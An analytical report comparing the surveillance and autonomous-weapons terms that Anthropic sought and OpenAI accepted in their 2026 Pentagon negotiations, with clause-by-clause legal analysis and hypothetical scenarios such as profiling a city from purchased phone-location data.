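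Bloomberg Law reported, citing a person familiar with the talks, that in the week of the deadline the Pentagon offered Anthropic terms that included some of the company's own proposed language on surveillance and autonomy. Anthropic thought the department could still set those limits aside when it considered this necessary. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had also considered relying on cloud-only deployment to rule out autonomous weapons but judged this inadequate. Anthropic probably turned down an offer broadly like the one OpenAI accepted, but no public document shows that it received the same text.

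The clearest difference concerned commercial data about Americans. Frenkel and colleagues reported that, in the last hours before the deadline, Michael wanted Anthropic to allow bulk collection and analysis of this data. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) confirms that the Pentagon refused to include such a ban. The terms that OpenAI published on 28 February also lacked one, because they covered only "private information".

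Three days after the deadline, the Pentagon agreed to add wording for OpenAI that explicitly mentions commercially acquired personal information. Metz reported that some observers saw this as proof that the Pentagon had given OpenAI what it refused Anthropic. They have a good case on commercial data, although the new wording covers only deliberate surveillance and may be weaker than the promise Anthropic wanted. Michael may have offered Anthropic something similar in the draft he called "very close" on 4 March. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that people at Anthropic or advising Amodei also believed the two sides had been very close to a deal.

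OpenAI wrote on 28 February, "We don't know why Anthropic could not reach this deal", but people at the company suggested reasons. Altman said Anthropic "seemed more focused on specific prohibitions in the contract" than on citing existing laws, and "may have wanted more operational control". Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thought people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff". At the staff meeting on 27 February, one of OpenAI's national security officials had blamed Amodei for offending the Pentagon's leaders, partly through his blog posts.

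Sources told Frenkel and colleagues that personal relations also played some part, and that Michael preferred Altman, who had courted the Trump administration, to Amodei. If that preference affected the outcome, a request for equal terms could not have helped Anthropic much.

### Whether the deal could calm the dispute

OpenAI's remaining reason was that an agreement would "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and the AI companies. Altman thought the existing path was dangerous for Anthropic, for competition and for the country. Kahn says the underlying fear was that the government might nationalise an AI company or force one to supply its technology. The fear had some basis, because Hegseth had already threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. A deal that preserved a company's safeguards might have shown both sides a way out of the dispute. Altman said OpenAI would "look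 like geniuses" if the deal worked and would continue to be called "rushed and uncareful" if it did not.

Amodei thought the deal had the opposite effect. The Decoder reported that, in a leaked memo to staff, he accused Altman of "undercutting our public support" to make it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic. Anthropic's bargaining position also depended on how hard Claude was to replace. On 27 February Axios reported that replacing it could become much harder for the Pentagon if other leading companies held to the same limits. Each day OpenAI stayed out therefore made it harder for the Pentagon to break with Anthropic.

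OpenAI did not start the confrontation. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, before Altman's call with Michael, and Trump told Hegseth on the morning of 27 February that he had a post against Anthropic ready. But the framework with OpenAI gave Michael an alternative while he was still bargaining with Anthropic. Frenkel and colleagues link it to the Pentagon's decision not to give Anthropic more time that evening, when people on both sides thought they were only a few words apart. OpenAI announced its deal hours after those talks had failed, so the announcement could not have eased them. At most, it could have helped to prevent the formal designation that followed.

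OpenAI replied that it had argued for Anthropic throughout. Altman said he had opposed the designation to the Pentagon before and after signing. According to Metz, Altman warned that the designation would have a chilling effect on the department's relations with the technology industry. He publicly called it "a very bad decision". He also admitted that a later dispute over what is legal could expose OpenAI to the same treatment.

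This is good evidence that Altman did not want the government to punish Anthropic, but it does not address the objection about leverage. OpenAI could have refused to sign until the Pentagon withdrew its threat, but there is no public sign that it did. Refusing might not have worked, since the Pentagon was also talking to Google and could have used compulsion instead of compromising.

Hegseth designated Anthropic on 3 March despite Altman's appeals. By 1 May the Pentagon had announced agreements for classified systems with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, but not Anthropic (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). The Decoder presumed that the other seven had accepted OpenAI's usage terms, though the Pentagon had published almost no details. OpenAI's example may have made signing easier for them, but they may also have signed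 because they wanted the work or had seen what happened to Anthropic.

On 28 February, Altman conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". On 2 March, he wrote in a message to employees, which he then shared on X, that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to get the agreement out on Friday 27 February. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been trying to avoid "a much worse outcome", but that "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

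Altman apologised for the haste and the poor communication but did not say that OpenAI should have refused the deal. Two days earlier, however, he had defended that haste as a way to de-escalate. OpenAI had also said on 28 February that it was confident the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans under the agreement. But by 2 March Altman had gone back to Michael to rework the surveillance terms, and that night the two sides had agreed on new wording but had not yet formally signed it.

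## The limits on domestic surveillance, clause by clause

OpenAI and the Pentagon revised the surveillance terms of their agreement within three days of announcing it, so this section compares both OpenAI versions with the limit Anthropic wanted. All three restrict surveillance of Americans. They differ mainly on surveillance that is already legal, especially the analysis of personal records the government has bought.

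### The three texts

Anthropic's limit is the hardest to compare because only descriptions of the draft clause are public. Amodei had ruled out "mass domestic surveillance" even where it is legal. His example was the government buying detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. He supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

One phrase from the draft became public through Amodei's leaked memo to staff. As quoted by TechYes (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He said this was the one line that "exactly matched this scenario we were most worried about". If his account is right, Anthropic named the practice it feared in its draft and did not rely only on the word "surveillance".

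The clause that OpenAI published on 28 February limits surveillance in three ways. When the Pentagon handles "private information" for intelligence activities, it must comply with four named legal authorities and with its own directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". It may not use the model for "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities". It also may not use the model for domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits. The legal term "U.S. persons" covers citizens and permanent residents but not, for example, a foreign student on a visa.

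The wording announced on 2 March adds two sentences. The main one bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the model for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The other states the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using commercially acquired data. OpenAI described these sentences as additions, so the February clause presumably still applies.

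| | Anthropic's exception | OpenAI's February clause | The March wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use | "mass domestic surveillance" | "unconstrained monitoring" | "domestic surveillance", if intentional |
| Data covered | Any, including purchased records | "private information" | Includes "commercially acquired" information |
| Relation to the law | Applies even where the law permits the use | "as consistent with these authorities" | "Consistent with applicable laws" |
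| What the public has seen | Descriptions and one phrase | Contract excerpt | Contract excerpt |

Neither OpenAI excerpt contains the word "mass". OpenAI's later wording, from March, is stricter than Anthropic's exception in one respect, because surveillance of a single American could breach it, while Anthropic's exception covered only large-scale surveillance.

### The laws that OpenAI's clause names

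Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI defended the list of laws in the question session on X. According to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026), she said OpenAI had accepted "all lawful uses" but had required the Pentagon to define in the contract the laws that constrained it. The list adds no restrictions beyond those in the laws it names. Including them in the contract could protect OpenAI if the laws later changed, though lawyers dispute this.

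The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and in many cases requires the government to get a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get phone-location histories from a phone company. The police in that case had compelled the company to hand over the records. Government lawyers have argued that an agency needs no warrant to buy similar data on the open market, as any other customer could.

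The Pentagon has acted on that view. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* cites a 2021 New York Times report that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data and used it without a warrant. The Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved this. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, described the law the same way in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*. He said agencies may buy data from brokers and no law stops them from having an AI model analyse it, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance.

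The National Security Act of 1947 created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Council, and later amendments set out how intelligence agencies report to Congress. The Act denies the CIA police powers, but it mostly covers how the government organises and oversees intelligence. Little in it would stop the Pentagon from studying records it had bought.

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after investigations exposed spying on Americans. It generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect from American companies the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each person. Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they can collect the messages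 Americans exchange with targeted foreigners.

This is incidental collection, in which an agency gathers Americans' data while targeting someone else. The agency knows this will happen, so "incidental" does not mean accidental. Rules limit how long agencies can keep the data and how they can search it, but in some circumstances they can search it for a particular American. Scott's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* treats incidental collection and data purchases as two loopholes that let the government get around the warrant requirement. Scott, who directs surveillance work at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, urged Congress to close both before renewing Section 702.

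Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the intelligence collection that FISA does not, especially abroad. It authorises surveillance as well as restricting it, because agencies can collect, keep and share information about U.S. persons under procedures that the Attorney General approves. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, concluded that OpenAI's agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance", as Nolan reports. Masnick argued that agencies acting under the order pick up Americans' messages when they tap communications outside the country.

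The order also predates modern AI by decades. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) argues that its rules are designed for separate records that officials can label, search and delete, while a model trained on data stores statistical patterns. This mismatch would matter most if the Pentagon trained a model on Americans' data, and less if an analyst gave an already trained model records to read.

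OpenAI's clause also refers to the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which generally stops the military from enforcing domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. The act would not obviously prevent analysis that never led to a search or an arrest.

### A city's phone records

Suppose the Pentagon buys a year of phone-location records for an American city, and an analyst asks a model to build a profile of every resident. Brokers usually sell such records without names, as a list of times and coordinates for each phone. The model can guess a person's home from where the phone is at night, and their workplace from where it is on weekdays. It can find a name by matching the home address with voter or property records. It can then list the clinics, churches and political meetings the person visited. The model could do this for everyone in the city, rather than just the few people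 a team of analysts could cover by hand.

Anthropic's exception would forbid this request, even if the Pentagon bought the records legally. The request is nearly identical to Amodei's own example, and a whole city is "mass" by any ordinary standard. The Pentagon's best argument would be that studying records it already owns is not surveillance. The phrase about bulk acquired data would have ruled out that argument, which may explain why both sides cared so much about the phrase.

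The February clause contains a real restriction that critics paid little attention to. The directives it cites require a defined foreign intelligence purpose, and profiling every resident of a city has none. But this part of the clause applies only to "intelligence activities", and a military command might describe the profiling as something else, such as base security planning. It also applies only to "private information", and the Pentagon's manual for its intelligence units, DoD Manual 5240.01, treats information that the public can buy as publicly available. According to Axios' *Scoop* on the March changes, the original wording would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs".

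The ban on "unconstrained monitoring" has the same gap, because it too covers only private information. It is also unclear what counts as a constraint. Techdirt argued that, by the government's standards, surveillance under any rule is constrained. If analysts had to log their searches and delete the profiles after five years, the Pentagon could call the monitoring constrained.

That reading is aggressive because it would leave the ban with almost nothing to forbid, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make a contract term pointless. But the words "as consistent with these authorities" give it some support. They could mean that the listed laws forbid unconstrained monitoring and so the contract does too, or that the contract forbids only the monitoring those laws already forbid and so adds nothing.

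Field (2026) took the less protective view in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*, an analysis for The Verge. She wrote that the Pentagon could buy bulk location data and use OpenAI's models to map Americans' typical movements, much as in this example. A source familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations told her that every line of OpenAI's terms depended on whether a use was technically legal. The source is anonymous, but the published text supports the claim fairly well. The Verge published the analysis before OpenAI announced the March wording, so her criticism applies only to the February clause. At least one OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, agreed with her, calling the contract's guardrails "not really operative except as window dressing", according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*.

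OpenAI rejected this reading. Its spokesperson Kate Waters told Field that the Pentagon could not use the system to analyse Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". On that interpretation the city profile would be a breach, but none of those terms appears in the published clause. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, noted that Waters's assurance was heavily qualified and said it was "not a complete prohibition".

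Waters also said that the Pentagon had not asked OpenAI to support this kind of analysis. That may be true, though Michael had reportedly asked Anthropic only days earlier to allow it. The Decoder adds that the data Michael had in mind included credit card transactions as well as locations and browsing histories.

When someone on X asked Mulligan whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data at scale under the contract, she replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept called this false, citing a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that described purchases of such data, including by the Pentagon. Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analysed Americans' data "for years". If OpenAI's negotiators shared Mulligan's belief, they would have seen little need for a separate ban on purchased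 data. That would help explain why the company was confident on 28 February but needed new wording by 2 March.

The March wording deals with most of the problem, because profiling every resident is deliberate, most residents are U.S. persons, and the records are commercially acquired. The word "identifiable" also helps cover records that arrive without names. A Pentagon lawyer would struggle to argue that a list of where someone sleeps, works and worships is not "tracking", though the argument would be easier if the model never touched location data. Brad Carson, a former under secretary and general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would use the word "surveillance" for building dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds, but the ambiguity he described is real, because the published wording defines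 none of its key terms.

In this example, the ordinary meaning of the March wording leads to nearly the same result as Anthropic's exception. The main difference is that OpenAI's terms do not cover foreign residents who are not U.S. persons, while a ban on all "domestic" surveillance might have covered them.

### When the target is a foreigner

The example becomes harder if the Pentagon buys the same records to investigate a foreign intelligence officer who spent a month in the city. An analyst asks the model to find every phone that was often near his. The model has to search everyone's records, and most of the phones it finds will belong to neighbours and shop workers. Officials could describe the residents' data as incidental because the target is a foreigner, which would be similar to the legal argument about an intercepted email. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who buys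 records for a whole American city knows in advance that nearly all of them concern Americans.

Anthropic allowed lawful counterintelligence, so it accepted the purpose of such a search but objected to the source of the data. The promise it wanted about commercial data would apparently have applied regardless of the target. Yet the FISA material that Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) analyse with Claude includes Americans' messages, so its terms would have allowed a large amount of incidental collection. Critics who attacked OpenAI for permitting incidental collection rarely mentioned that Anthropic had offered to permit some of it too.

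The February clause would probably allow the search. The Pentagon has a defined foreign intelligence purpose and could point to the rules its analysts follow. Field wrote more broadly that, under the same clause, the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models to search foreign intelligence databases on a large scale for information on Americans.

The March wording would probably allow the initial search as well, because the Pentagon is deliberately tracking the foreigner and not his neighbours. But the model might find a phone that was near his on five evenings, and the analyst might then ask for a full profile of its owner, a local teacher. The analyst would then be deliberately tracking an American with purchased data, which the March wording, taken literally, forbids. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would not have forbidden it, because the teacher is one person, but the promise Anthropic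 proposed about commercial data might have.

A literal reading, however, would also stop the military from using the model to investigate an American soldier suspected of spying, even though the law permits this under certain procedures. The Pentagon probably did not mean to give that up, so its lawyers have a strong reason to read "consistent with applicable laws" as permitting any surveillance of Americans that the law allows. That interpretation would weaken the protection for other Americans.

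### What the qualifying words leave open

"Consistent with applicable laws" is the most important qualification in the March wording. It could explain why the Pentagon will not use the model to spy on Americans, namely that existing laws protect them, or it could limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. The second sentence, which mentions buying commercial data, is good evidence against the narrower reading. The government already considers such purchases legal, so a ban on only illegal surveillance would hardly need to mention them. A court would probably try to give that sentence some effect. But it begins "For the avoidance of doubt", which suggests that it clarifies the main ban rather than creating a separate one, so the Pentagon could argue that the same limit applies to both.

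Critics who distrust the phrase have a precedent in the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records under a secret interpretation of FISA, which the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The programme had run for years before the leak, and the law restrained it only in 2015, when a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it and Congress ended it. According to Field, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years had come with a legal memo.

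A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept anonymously that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" would let the military do what it liked and then say "whoops, sorry, didn't mean to". The outlet compared "intentionally" with an answer that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, gave the Senate in March 2013. Senator Ron Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Edward Snowden's documents showed a few months later that the agency routinely did.

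Such words can also serve an innocent purpose. An officer who asks a model about a foreign shipping company may get back the name of an American employee, and without a test of intention, every result like this could breach the contract. But Anthropic had cited the risk of such accidents, which OpenAI's wording excuses, as a reason to keep Claude away from domestic surveillance. The seriousness of the gap depends on what the Pentagon must do once it discovers the mistake, which the published excerpts don't specify.

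The Pentagon's public replies did little to clarify the wording. It told Axios that it "does not engage in any unlawful domestic surveillance with or without an AI system". This did not answer the main complaint, which was about lawful surveillance. After the March changes, an official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". That is plausible if the Pentagon's real objection was to a supplier's veto over lawful operations. But only three days earlier, it had refused Anthropic a ban on using commercial data. Either it changed its position under public pressure, or it believed that OpenAI's wording, with its references to intention and existing law, would restrict it less than Anthropic's.

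### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This could protect Americans more than any of the wording about surveillance, because it would keep the models away from the NSA's store of intercepted communications. It would presumably also exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had bought location data before.

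However, the exclusion is not in the contract language that OpenAI published with it. OpenAI quoted the two new sentences on surveillance word for word but only described the Pentagon's assurance about the agencies. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Intercept that a real restriction of this kind would be in the contract, not in a tweet. Carson told NBC News, in remarks that the San Antonio Observer repeated, that he had concluded that the provision "doesn't really exist". He thought it implausible that the Pentagon would give up OpenAI's tools for intelligence analysis during a war with Iran.

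Carson offered no direct evidence, and OpenAI's statement that a new agreement would be necessary is specific enough to embarrass the company if false. Still, OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing one more sentence of the contract, but Mulligan refused, telling a user on X that she was not "obligated to share contract language". She added that she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place, so the exclusion may not be permanent.

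Even a binding exclusion would not cover all military intelligence work. American law separates military operations, which mostly come under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, from intelligence activities under Title 50. Before the March changes, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that Mulligan had told him the contract did not cover Title 50 work by the intelligence community. Jain told Nolan that this narrowed the problem but did not solve it, because military units working under Title 10 can also analyse commercial data. Excluding whole agencies is a better safeguard because it does not depend on how lawyers classify each task. But regional military commands and U.S. Cyber Command are not intelligence agencies, so the exclusion would not cover them. The regional commands have their own intelligence staffs, and Cyber Command has long shared a commander with the NSA. Poulson reports in *OpenAI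 contract with US Cyber Command* that OpenAI has had a contract with the command.

### Whether the two sides signed the March wording

The new wording was still unsigned when Axios reported it on the night of 2 March. OpenAI's announcement said that it and the Pentagon had "worked together to add additional language to our agreement", which could describe either a finished amendment or an agreed draft. By 4 March some summaries treated the change as complete. GigaLaw's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Agreement to Prohibit Domestic Surveillance*, for example, reported that OpenAI said the deal "had been amended".

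The signature matters because only officials with specific written authority can bind the government in federal contracting. An understanding between Altman and Michael would carry political weight, but OpenAI might not be able to enforce it.

No signed copy of the March wording appears to be public. The Intercept obtained the amendment of 27 February, but it predates the new sentences, and the Pentagon redacted large parts of it before release. Nate Evans later said that the signed agreement reflects OpenAI's red lines. His statement does not confirm that the agreement contains the March wording, because OpenAI had said much the same about the February clause.

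The Pentagon's handling of the records has added to the uncertainty. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that another OpenAI document, which contains the disputed request for "minimal refusal rates", was the signed version. Hours later the lawyer told the outlet to disregard this, and days later said the document was not final. The lawyer promised to send the correct one but gave no date. OpenAI did not provide the full contract either.

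## The limits on autonomous weapons, clause by clause

Both companies said their models would not run autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limit applied whether or not the Pentagon had approved the weapon. OpenAI's contract clause applies only where existing rules require human control, and the Pentagon's rules can allow weapons that choose their own targets.

### Where the human decision comes

An AI system can help people choose targets without controlling any weapon. It analyzes reports and images, then suggests and ranks sites to attack, and an officer decides. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that American commanders used against Iran, works roughly like this. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI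 Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He said it then finds the unit best placed to strike each target and proposes attack routes and munitions.

In a partly autonomous weapon, a person picks the target. The Pentagon calls these weapons semi-autonomous and defines them in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Such a weapon may find, track, identify and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as an operator keeps control over which ones it engages. The operator can choose a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model.

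A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. The directive's definition also includes weapons with a human supervisor who can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons more narrowly, as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selection and attack, so supervised weapons are a borderline case for Anthropic. They include defences that must react to incoming missiles faster than a person could approve each shot, similar to the example Michael put to Amodei in December.

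### Anthropic's limit and the reliability argument

Amodei described Anthropic's limit as covering "fully autonomous weapons", while the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" in Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon. The two phrases may cover slightly different systems. A system that only shoots down unmanned drones, for example, is autonomous but arguably not lethal.

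Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called partly autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be needed. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's models are unreliable. According to the court record, a language model can produce answers that its makers did not intend, or repeat mistaken judgments from its training data, and these risks grow when it acts with little or no supervision. In a weapon, such an error could kill people before anyone noticed it.

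Amodei also argued that, without proper oversight, these weapons could not be trusted to show the "critical judgment" of trained troops. A soldier ordered to attack a certain kind of truck may hold fire on seeing children climb out of it, but a weapon that recognises trucks very accurately could still fire.

Battlefield experience gives the reliability argument some support. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. The outlet also cited Pentagon figures from 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old and concern image recognition, so they are weak evidence of how Claude would perform in 2026.

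The Pentagon has a good answer to the reliability argument, because its directive already requires testing. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive also calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. That standard would be hard for a large language model to meet, since the government itself described such models in court as black boxes. If Claude was as unreliable as Amodei believed, it should have failed these tests, and a contractual ban would have been unnecessary.

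But the directive sets no specific threshold. It requires "sufficient confidence", and Pentagon officials decide how much is sufficient. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that did not depend on their decision. However, Amodei also did not say what level of performance would satisfy the company, so the Pentagon could reasonably have feared a ban with no end date. If the Pentagon had accepted his offer of joint research, the two sides might have produced a shared standard.

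### OpenAI's clause and the policy behind it

OpenAI stated its red line without exceptions: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." But the clause in its contract bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already "requires human control".

No statute seems to prohibit the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare, and Warren (2026) wrote in a letter to Hegseth on 6 July that no law does. That leaves Pentagon policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

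Judgment is a looser requirement than control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the directive requires broader human involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The primer also quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can change with the weapon and the situation. The service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) adds that a person can satisfy the requirement by assessing the area and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

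The directive sets out how to get such weapons approved, and the primer corrects some news reports that described American policy as a ban. Before formal development, three officials must agree: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In 2026 the research under secretary was Emil Michael, who negotiated with both AI companies. The officials check that the design allows human judgment, keeps attacks within a set time and area, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has passed a preliminary legal review. Before the military puts the weapon into use, the same officials must approve it again, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces Michael. They then check for test results and a completed legal review.

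Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend a base or ship by attacking objects, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need". Under a law for the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon must tell Congress when it grants a waiver.

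Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the review is in practice. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, according to a congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). When the group asked for an update in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The Pentagon may have built nothing that needed the review, or it may have reviewed weapons without telling the public. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic, which examined the 2023 version of the directive with Human Rights Watch, warned that it could help bring such weapons about instead of controlling them. Specialists who spoke to Breaking Defense found no major new limits in the directive but considered it useful because it showed developers how to get through the review process.

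Under this policy, OpenAI's clause forbids little. The directive mentions operator control mainly in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which requires the operator to control the choice of target. It also forbids commanders to modify a weapon to operate outside its category without new approval. The clause would therefore stop an officer from connecting an OpenAI model to a semi-autonomous missile and letting the model choose the target, but the directive would stop that anyway.

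A court might instead read "human control" as a loose term for the judgment that the directive requires. The clause would then have more effect, but officials must already find that a weapon allows appropriate judgment before they approve it. To object to an approved weapon, OpenAI would have to argue that the Pentagon had misapplied its own policy.

The next sentence of the contract also implies that autonomous systems may use AI, since it requires rigorous testing for "any use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". It cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. OpenAI argued that such references would hold the Pentagon to today's standards even if the policy later changed. This may well protect the testing requirement, although the words "Department policy" in the main limit are undated. But the 2023 directive permits autonomous weapons, so keeping it in force would preserve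 that permission as well as the safeguards.

The policy could still change. Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to modify the directive and how the Pentagon decides what level of judgment is appropriate. The Pentagon must notify Congress of any change within 30 days, but this requirement doesn't let Congress block the change. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Coons and Reed, would write into law requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports progress in the Senate toward such rules. If Congress required human control by statute, OpenAI's clause would become stronger without any change to the contract.

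### An approved drone system that gets a language model

Suppose the Pentagon has approved an autonomous drone system that hunts mobile missile launchers. A commander chooses an area and a time, and the drones find and attack vehicles that match a stored description. The designers now want a language model to pick the most dangerous launcher, using the drones' reports and recent intelligence, and send a drone to destroy it. No person would see the choice before the attack.

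The existing approval would probably not cover this version. The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms differ so much from the approved ones that the weapon falls outside what the officials considered. Replacing a fixed description with a language model's judgment looks like such a change. The designers would have to return to the officials, who might refuse approval because nobody could explain the model's choices well enough.

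Even if the officials approved the change, Anthropic's terms would forbid the Pentagon to use Claude in this system, because it selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The ban applies however much testing the Pentagon has done. Anthropic could agree to lift it if the company came to trust the model, but the Pentagon could not lift it alone.

OpenAI's published clause would probably permit the same system. After the approval, no law or policy would require a human to control the choice of launcher. The Pentagon could also argue that the model was not acting "independently", since a commander had picked the area and released the drones. If the designers had skipped the review, the Pentagon would more likely be in breach, because the contract also requires its uses to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". But OpenAI's red line would rule out the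 system whether or not it had been reviewed. Because the clause does not contain that limit, OpenAI would have to enforce it through its technical safeguards or by refusing the work.

Small changes to an officer's role would affect the answer. Neither company's terms would forbid the system if an officer had to approve every target. If the officer could only cancel an attack within ten seconds, the weapon would still be autonomous under the directive. Anthropic would probably object because the machine would be making the choice, but the Pentagon could reply that a human was still in the loop.

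| Who chooses the target | Pentagon policy | Anthropic's exception | OpenAI's published clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer, from a list that a model suggests | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| An officer, and the weapon then guides itself | Permits after testing | Permits | Permits |
| The weapon, while an officer can stop it | Permits, often with senior review | Unclear | Probably permits |
| The weapon, with no one supervising | Permits after senior review or a waiver | Forbids | Probably permits after approval |

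### Whether the cloud rules these weapons out

OpenAI was also confident because its agreement covers only models that run in data centres. It wrote that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning a model on the weapon itself. If that is true, the weak clause matters much less, because the Pentagon would not have a model it could put on such a weapon.

The military's main reason for wanting such weapons supports OpenAI's position. According to the Congressional Research Service, the weapons are expected to be useful where communications are poor or cut off by the enemy. A drone that needs a distant data centre to choose its targets cannot choose them once its link is jammed. A large model may also take several seconds to answer, which is too slow to steer a missile or stop one about to hit a ship.

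But the drone system in the example does not need a model on board. Each drone could send its reports to a cloud model over a satellite link, receive a target and use simpler software to fly there. A few seconds' delay would hardly matter if the launchers were parked. If the link failed, the drone could circle or return to base. A cloud model could choose every target if the enemy could not jam the link.

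The Pentagon's definitions support this objection. They count a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further action by an operator, wherever its software runs. The Department of Defense also provides for "networked defense", in which the weapon is somewhere other than the base it protects. People can already use Maven to plan much of an attack through software on a network. If the military removed the officer's approval and sent Maven's recommendations straight to the weapons, a model in a data centre would be directing an autonomous attack.

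OpenAI's claim is therefore too broad. Cloud-only deployment prevents the Pentagon from putting OpenAI's model on a drone that must work without communications, but a remote model could still choose targets for weapons that stay connected. Anthropic reportedly judged the same safeguard inadequate. OpenAI is better able to notice such a use than Anthropic was, because it planned to run classifiers on its models and involve staff with security clearances.

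### Target identification and the Minab strike

A Congressional Research Service report on the dispute, updated in April 2026, found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The military was already using Claude to help find targets. Neither company's terms forbid this use if a human approves the attack. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that U.S. Central Command had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" in the strikes on Iran. The strikes began hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

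With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

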